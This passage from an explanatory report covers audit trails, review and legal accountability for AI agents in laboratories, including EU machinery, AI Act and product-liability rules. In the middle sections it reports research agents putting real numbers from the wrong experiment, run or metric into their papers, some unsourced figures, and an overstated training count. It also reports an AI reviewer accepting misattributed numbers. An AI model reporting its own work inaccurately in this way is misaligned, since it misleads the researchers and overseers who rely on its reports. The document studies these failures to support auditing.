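| Derived value | (1,000 − 520) / (1,000 − 200) = 60%; one well, one day; script hash 03fd | Shows which data and which formula |

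Software can fill in every field except the approval, and it should not create the derived value if the raw file or the script is missing.

### Tracing a disputed result

A week later, a chemist tests compound 217 again from a fresh vial and measures 4% inhibition. She works backwards from the report.

The script's hash matches the approved version, and running it again on the raw file gives 60%, so the arithmetic is right. The raw file's hash also matches, and well F09 does read 520, so the agent reported what the instrument measured. The reader had passed calibration six days earlier. The command matches the approved plan, and the refused request for a higher gain never reached the device.

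That leaves the sample. The dispenser filled F09 from position C1 of the rack in slot 3. According to the plate map the agent loaded at 18:05, that was rack 3, which holds compound 217 in C1. But the technician had taken out racks 3 and 4 at 18:32 to clear a jam, and a scanner entry from 18:34 shows rack 4 in slot 3. Rack 4 holds compound 313 in C1.

The 60% therefore probably belongs to compound 313, and the chemist can test that directly. Each rack holds 96 compounds, so the log also shows that 192 results have the wrong names, which the laboratory can correct without repeating the screen. The agent wrote "all racks are in place" in its conversation, and that was true at the time. Without the scanner entry, the trace would have ended at the agent's map, and the chemist would probably have dismissed compound 217 as a false positive and never looked at compound 313.

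After a case like this, the laboratory should have software compare the map with the scanner before every dispensing step.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Research agents make a similar mistake when they write papers. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examines submissions to Into the Unknown, a public benchmark in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems, ran experiments on computers and wrote up the results. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on research integrity.

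The researchers took 256 numbers from 18 submissions and looked for the source of each in the agent's files. They set aside 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 matched the result that the paper described, 47 were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run, and six had no source in the files. The 47 misattributed numbers therefore made up 89% of the 53 unsupported ones, or 81% after a correction for how the researchers had drawn the sample. The other six may not have been invented, since some appeared to come from earlier literature or from calculations that the agent never saved.

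The AI judge's verdicts fit this pattern. It gave a fail on 52% of the checks on whether the paper matched the code, but on only 1% of the checks for hard-coded values. In one submission, the paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320.

Searching the files for a reported number is a poor test of whether they support it, because the search accepted 87–95% of unsupported numbers. Longer logs make the test less reliable because they contain more numbers that match by chance. The team's checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels on the result in the file. It then tries slightly different values to see whether they would also have matched.

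The checker approved 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those were right. But among the numbers it didn't approve, 57% were traceable in one sample and 72% in the other, so a number that fails to match needs a closer look but isn't necessarily wrong. Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the human reviewers, accepted 95% of the traceable numbers but also 19 of the 47 misattributed ones. Among the numbers that the team hadn't used for tuning, both methods accepted 52, and 51 of those were right.

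Most of the errors have an obvious equivalent at a bench.

| Error in the papers | Equivalent at a bench | Link in the log that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| A standard deviation reported as an average error | Scatter between wells reported as the signal | Name of the statistic, stored with the number |
| The baseline's result reported for the new method | A control well's reading reported for a compound | Sample identity, from a scanner |
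| One run's result reported as the average of three | One day's plate reported as the average of three days | List of raw files used in the calculation |
| A result from a different condition | A reading at 37 °C reported as one at 25 °C | Settings recorded by the device |
| A time of 1.57 seconds reported as a factor of 1.57 | A pump's running time reported as a dilution factor | Unit, stored with the number |

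Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend inserting numbers from the result files instead of having the agent retype them, which they expect would remove most of the misattribution. At a bench, the agent could write only the entry number in its draft, and software would fill in the value with its sample, statistic and unit. The agent could still choose the wrong entry, but the label next to the number wouldn't match the sentence around it. This wouldn't have caught the swapped racks, because the label was wrong.

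The exact shares come from one benchmark, and the two people who labelled the numbers are among the paper's authors.

### Rules for regulated laboratories

Companies that make medicines have had to keep records of this kind for decades. Most research labs are exempt, but the rules are a good source of ideas. Regulators summarise the rules as ALCOA: records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. A longer version, ALCOA+, adds complete, consistent, enduring and available.

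In the United States, the main rule for electronic records is Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, in force since 1997. It requires a secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trail of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete records. Changes must not obscure earlier information, and the company must keep the trail at least as long as the record itself. Each electronic signature must belong to one individual.

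The European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP) covers computerised systems in Annex 11. Under the 2011 version, which still applies, companies should consider an audit trail on the basis of risk. A draft revision from July 2025, *Annex 11* from PIC/S (an international co-operation scheme for medicines inspectorates), is far more specific. Under the draft, the trail must record who made a change, the old and new values, the time and the reason. No user may edit the trail, and only an administrator with no part in the regulated work may switch it off.

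A companion draft on artificial intelligence, PIC/S's *Annex 22*, excludes large language models from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, because they may give different outputs for the same input. In other uses, a qualified person must take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable. A fixed program that an agent wrote, like QuEra's laser controller, would probably count as ordinary software under Annex 11, and the company would have to validate it before use.

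The exclusion may not last. Many respondents to the consultation opposed a categorical ban, according to GMP Publishing. ISPE, an industry association, asked regulators to allow language models even in critical uses after rigorous evaluation. The European Medicines Agency then scheduled a workshop for 30 June 2026 to help shape a risk-based approach to generative AI. The annex was still a draft in August, according to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026). The inspectors aim to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026, according to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, but this is not the date the rules take effect. For veterinary medicines, requirements on computerised systems and data integrity have been directly binding EU law since 16 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *A New Regulatory Landscape For Veterinary Manufacturers*.

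Agents make several of these requirements harder to meet, especially attribution. PIC/S expects every user to have a personal account and treats shared accounts that can change data as a violation. If an agent works under a technician's login, the log will list hundreds of commands under her name that she never saw. A general account named "agent" avoids this but doesn't show whose request the agent was carrying out. The best arrangement is probably a separate account for each agent, with every entry naming the person who started the session and the person who approved the plan. The draft's account rules assume human users, so a regulated company should agree on this arrangement with its quality unit before adopting it.

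The draft also requires the trail to log "all manual user interactions". An agent's commands aren't manual, so a system could satisfy the wording without logging any of them.

The reasons recorded for changing data are another weak point. The draft has the system ask for a reason whenever somebody changes a value, and it expects reviewers to verify that reason. An agent will always supply a fluent reason, so the reviewer should compare it with the device events. For example, if an agent says it removed an outlier because of a bubble, the record should include a photograph of the bubble.

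A summary the agent writes at the end of a night isn't a contemporaneous record, and a number it has retyped isn't an original one. Records may not endure if they exist only on a model vendor's servers, so the laboratory needs its own copy of the conversation. An agent shouldn't have a password that works as a signature, because the log could then show an approval that no person gave.

Old instruments may have no electronic audit trail. PIC/S guidance accepts a paper record of changes until a suitable system is available, according to *How to handle Legacy Systems if no Audit Trail is available*. An agent can't sign a paper logbook, so a person would have to be present, which is a good reason to connect these instruments to agents last.

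### What to keep and who reads it

Text is cheap to store. AutoDNA's longest run had 11,382 hardware operations. At 2 kilobytes per entry, the log would take up about 23 megabytes, and a 2-megabyte photograph of every operation would add 23 gigabytes. Fast signals are different. One oscilloscope channel that takes 10 million readings a second, at 2 bytes each, would fill

20 MB/s × 203.5 h × 3,600 s/h ≈ 14.7 terabytes

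over the same run. A sensible policy is to keep all text entries and raw result files, a once-a-second summary of fast signals, and the full signal for ten seconds around each alarm. With 12 alarms, that is only 2.4 gigabytes.

The log should last as long as anyone may rely on the result. Current EU guidance requires manufacturers to keep records of a batch of medicine for one year after the batch expires or five years after its release, whichever is longer. A research group might keep log entries, raw files and scripts for as long as it stands by the paper, and delete large signal recordings once somebody has independently confirmed the result. When it archives a file, it should check that the hash of the archived copy matches the original's before deleting the original.

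Logs are easier to store than to read. At ten seconds per entry, a person would need nearly 32 hours to read AutoDNA's log. PIC/S accepts that reviewing everything may not be effective and recommends choosing what to review based on risk. Software can pick out refusals, human interventions, repeated measurements, changed scripts, gaps in time, and claims that disagree with device events. A random sample can also catch problems that nobody thought to search for. If 1% of entries contain an error that a reader would recognise, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of those entries about 95% of the time, and reading the sample takes 50 minutes.

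Under the draft, the reviewer should have taken no direct part in the work, and the review should normally be finished before a batch goes on sale. *Responsibilities for the Audit Trail (Review)* reports that the department that generated the data usually does the review. A colleague from that department who didn't supervise the run would fit both the draft and current practice, and would know what a normal overnight run looks like. *Executing the Audit Trail Review* notes that laboratories usually work from a checklist. A language model can help sort the entries, but one that accepts 19 of 47 misattributed numbers shouldn't be the only reviewer.

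Even an accurate log helps catch problems only if someone reads it. *From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that lost access to one of the climate simulations it was analysing. The agent substituted a different model configuration and logged the change correctly, but the substitution altered what the combined result meant. The team identified the problem when it audited the session. In a laboratory, an agent might similarly substitute a different reagent lot or a sample from another freezer. Software should copy any such substitution to the top of the report, and the result should not be released until the reviewer has accepted the substitution.

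## Naming who answers for the outcome

The log of the chemical screen shows who approved the plan and who moved the racks, but not who should answer for the 192 results with the wrong names. To decide that, a laboratory has to distinguish between doing a check, being accountable for it, and being legally liable when it fails.

Checking means looking, measuring or comparing. Someone who is accountable has to explain what happened and put it right. If someone is liable, a court or regulator can order compensation or a penalty. In the screen, software could have caught the swapped racks, but M. Okafor, who requested the work, is accountable and has to correct the results. Probably nobody is liable, unless a client paid for the list. An agent can do a check, but it can't be accountable or liable because it has no money, licence or job to lose.

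| Party | Check it is placed to do | What it can fairly answer for | How it may become liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Compare the bench with the plan; stop a run | Approvals she had the means to judge | Discipline at work; in rare cases, prosecution |
| Principal investigator | Review the design and the interpretation | Published claims, and the division of checks | Prosecution for neglecting a legal safety duty |
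| Employer | Inspect guards, training and workload | A safe workplace | Fines; compensation for injured staff |
| Integrator, who connects the devices | Test the devices together, including the stop button | Faults that appear only in combination | As manufacturer of the combined machine |
| Equipment maker | Test the device and its built-in limits | Safety in foreseeable use | Compensation for injuries from a defect |
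| Model developer | Test the model before release | Accurate statements about what the model can do | Perhaps as the maker of defective software |

A principal investigator can be held personally liable for laboratory safety. In December 2008, Sheharbano Sangji, a research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, suffered fatal burns while handling a chemical that ignites in air. Prosecutors charged the university's governing board and her professor, Patrick Harran, with felony violations of state safety law. The university settled in 2012. Harran agreed in 2014 to perform community service and pay $10,000, and he was not convicted.

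### Machinery and AI law in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive governs new machines. The regulation will also apply in Northern Ireland, according to a government paper published by the Northern Ireland Assembly. The regulation covers powered assemblies with at least one moving part, which normally includes a pipetting robot but excludes a bare circuit board.

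Machinery "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories" is exempt. A rig that a doctoral student builds for one thesis probably qualifies, but a robot arm from a catalogue doesn't. A permanent self-driving laboratory probably doesn't either, because the exemption covers only temporary use.

Outside that exemption, a laboratory can become a manufacturer without selling anything. The regulation treats several machines that work as an integral whole as one machine, and anyone who builds a machine for their own use as its manufacturer. A company that puts an arm, a plate reader and a liquid handler under one agent's control may therefore have to produce a risk assessment, technical documentation and a declaration of conformity for the combination, which could take much longer than connecting the devices.

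Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires human oversight only for systems the Act classifies as high-risk. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand the systems' limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the systems. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

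Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also removed machinery from the products that the oversight duty covers directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028.

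Most bench agents will probably never be classed as high-risk, because choosing experiments isn't among the listed uses and the Act exempts AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research. That exemption fits an agent built for one laboratory better than a general-purpose model that the laboratory rents. For an agent inside a machine, the classification depends partly on whether it is a safety component. The Omnibus's preamble excludes AI that serves only for automation or optimisation, but the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people. An agent is easier to keep out of that definition if a good interlock prevents its mistakes from injuring anyone.

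Most organisations that use AI at work already have a milder duty to take measures that support their staff's understanding of it. The Omnibus makes clear that they needn't guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Product liability

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Member states have until 9 December to put the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*.

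The directive counts software as a product, including software that customers use over the internet. Free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the defect, which gives equipment makers a strong reason to keep good logs.

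For a laboratory, the main limit is the type of damage this directive covers. A technician with a burnt hand can claim, but the laboratory can't claim for a ruined microscope or lost professional data, because the directive excludes such data and any property used exclusively for professional purposes. Compensation for those losses depends on the contract with the supplier and on national law.

A manufacturer can't use a contract to escape liability to the injured person. A third party's mistake doesn't reduce that liability, but the injured person's own fault may. If an operator approves a bad command and a defective machine then injures her colleague, her approval doesn't reduce the colleague's claim against the manufacturer. If the machine injures the operator herself, her approval may reduce her compensation.

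It is less clear whether a model developer would ever have to pay. If a laboratory decides to connect a heater to a language model that gives general advice to millions of customers, a court would have to decide how safe people are entitled to expect the model to be in that setting. A company that sells an agent specifically to run heaters would have a weaker defence.

### Employers' duties

Workplace law applies to a research bench more directly than product law does. In the EU, a 1989 directive makes employers responsible for workers' safety in every aspect of their work. Workers have duties of their own, but these don't displace the employer's responsibility, so the employer remains responsible even if a technician clicks "approve".

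In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) standard *Occupational exposure to hazardous chemicals in laboratories* covers small-scale chemical work that isn't part of production. It places the duties on the employer, who must have a written Chemical Hygiene Plan. According to OSHA's fact sheet *Laboratory Safety Chemical Hygiene Plan (CHP)*, the plan must name the people responsible for it and state which operations need the employer's prior approval. A laboratory could include "any reaction an agent proposes outside an approved campaign" among those operations.

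The motor bench needs a different rule, because its main hazards are mechanical. Under eCFR's *General requirements for all machines*, guards must protect the operator and other employees in the machine area from hazards such as rotating parts. The rule therefore protects a colleague who walks past while an agent tests new gains, as well as the engineer. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised serious hazards, which can include risks that no specific standard mentions.

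These American rules protect employees, so an unpaid student may fall outside them. Federal OSHA also doesn't cover staff of state universities, although states that run their own safety programmes must cover them. A university should apply one standard to everyone at the bench, because a robot arm is as dangerous to a student as to an employee.

### Professional and authorship rules

The US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics forbids engineers from signing documents on subjects in which they lack competence, or documents not prepared under their direction and control. An engineer can reasonably claim direction and control if they set an agent's task, follow its calculations and check the result, but not if they only receive the finished file.

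Formal sign-off mostly applies to buildings, public works and services offered to the public. Most US states exempt engineers who work on their own employer's products from licensing, so many firmware engineers never seal a document. Their companies can still adopt the same test for internal signatures.

Since 2023, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors has told journals not to list AI tools as authors, because a tool can't be responsible for the accuracy and integrity of the work. Nature and Science adopted similar policies that year. Human authors remain responsible for everything they submit, including material an AI system produced.

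The committee also expects every author to accept accountability for the whole work and to know which co-author is responsible for which part. This is hard when an agent has run thousands of reactions, because no author can inspect them all. But authors can at least answer for how they checked the work, for example by naming the person who compared a random sample of the reported numbers with the raw files. The paper isn't ready to submit if nobody can name that person.

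### The moral crumple zone

All these rules make a named person responsible, but the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has argued that it is often the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the person nearest to an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. That person takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation, despite having had little control over the system.

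At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators, misled by the readings they did have, thought there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed human error within two weeks. It took longer to establish that managers had ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters and that the control room was badly designed.

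Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian properly, and the car's original automatic braking was off while the software was driving. Attention still turned quickly to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

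In aviation, according to Elish, certification treats an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, only the pilot is considered to have failed. A laboratory creates the same arrangement when its software refers every case it can't judge to whoever is on call.

Elish's cases illustrate a pattern but don't measure how common it is, and she writes about public blame, not legal liability. She includes a counterexample, the Therac-25, where the manufacturer was blamed. The accidents came to light slowly, and the technicians couldn't see that the machine had malfunctioned. She also accepts that holding people accountable is reasonable, because machines can't be held accountable.

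### Why somebody still needs to be named

The obvious reply to Elish is that people have little reason to do a check that nobody in particular answers for. Under the cost rule for checks, a check that catches 80% of errors was worth $160 for the plate with a $10,000 sample. Suppose the check costs $50 of someone's time. If six parties share the loss equally, whoever checks saves only about $27 by spending $50, so each has a reason to leave it to the others. If one person bears the whole loss, that person saves the full $160 and does the check.

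But the same sum also supports Elish. Suppose the reviewer sees only a list of numbers and catches 5% of errors. The check is then worth

0.02 × 0.05 × $10,000 = $10

and she has no good reason to spend $50 on it, even if she bears the whole loss. To change her mind, the laboratory would have to threaten her with five times the loss, and she would still miss 19 errors in 20. Meanwhile, whoever designed the approval screen could raise the catch rate to 80%, which is worth another $150 per plate. If all the blame goes to the reviewer, the designer has no reason to bother.

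Blame works differently from money, and people have better reasons to check things than fear. Still, the two arguments are compatible. A laboratory needs to name someone for each check, and that person must be able to affect the result. The reviewer can't affect the quality of the approval screen, so someone else should answer for it.

### An operator who approved the agent's limits

Suppose an agent reads the manuals for a new bench and writes a file of 40 limits. It sets the heating block's maximum at 180 °C, a figure from the manual of a similar model, but the installed block's insulation is safe only up to 120 °C. An operator approves the file. Two weeks later, the agent requests 170 °C, the software allows it, and a colleague burns her hand putting out the smouldering insulation.

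The operator's name is on the approval, so people will blame her first. Whether that is fair depends on the conditions under which she approved the run. She may have had only ten minutes to check 40 limits, or 15 seconds each, without the manuals. She may also have been trained in cell culture and had no authority to postpone the work, which only her manager could do. In that case she is a moral crumple zone, someone blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, and the person who designed the procedure should answer for the error.

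Or perhaps each value appeared beside the relevant manual page and a photograph of the device's model plate, and she was an experienced equipment technician with a free afternoon who could reject any line. If she then approved the file after 40 seconds, it is fair to hold her accountable for missing the wrong model number, but somebody else still has to explain why the block had no thermal fuse.

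For machines within its scope, the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to set the limits of safety functions as part of their risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings where that could create a hazard. If the 180 °C limit was part of a safety function, the control system shouldn't have accepted it, no matter who approved it. If the laboratory built the machine for its own use, it counts as the manufacturer and must provide that protection.

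If the block was sound and the laboratory's own software contained the bad limit, the colleague may have no claim against the block's maker and would look to her employer instead. In most of the United States, she would receive workers' compensation without proving that anyone was at fault. None of these routes depends mainly on the operator's signature, so the signature protects the organisation less than managers may assume.

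### When it is fair to hold a reviewer responsible

The two versions of the story differ in the operator's evidence, time, competence and power to refuse. A reviewer should answer for an approval only if she had all four, and a laboratory can test for each before anything goes wrong.

The evidence shown to reviewers must come from a source other than the agent. Showing a limit next to the agent's summary of the manual isn't enough, because the summary may repeat the agent's mistake. Planted errors, such as a wrong model number, can test whether the screen shows reviewers the evidence they need. If competent reviewers with plenty of time rarely find the errors, that evidence is missing.

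The schedule has to include time for checking. At two minutes per limit, 40 limits take 80 minutes, and a manager who allows ten minutes has decided that most of them will go unchecked. The Machinery Regulation has a related rule that designers must take account of the need to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The AI Act's list of what an overseer needs doesn't mention time, though "support" could include it.

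Few people are competent to judge all 40 limits, so the file may need several signatures. A chemist can approve the maximum safe temperature for a solvent and leave the motor current limit to an engineer. Each signer should state what they did, such as "compared limits 1 to 12 with the data sheets for the installed devices". If they write only "approved", nobody can tell later whether they did their job.

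The power to refuse is the easiest of the four to grant on paper and withhold in practice. If a reviewer has approved 500 requests and refused none, the requests may all have been good, or refusing may mean an argument with her supervisor each time. Planted errors also help to show which is true, since a reviewer who recognises a fault and approves the request anyway probably doesn't feel free to refuse.

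If the reviewer lacks something needed to check the work, accountability should move to whoever could have supplied it. That is usually the principal investigator for time and staffing, the integrator for the evidence shown on screen, and the employer for training and for protecting people who refuse. The laboratory should record those names beside the reviewer's before the agent's first run, because after an accident everyone involved will have a reason to blame someone else.
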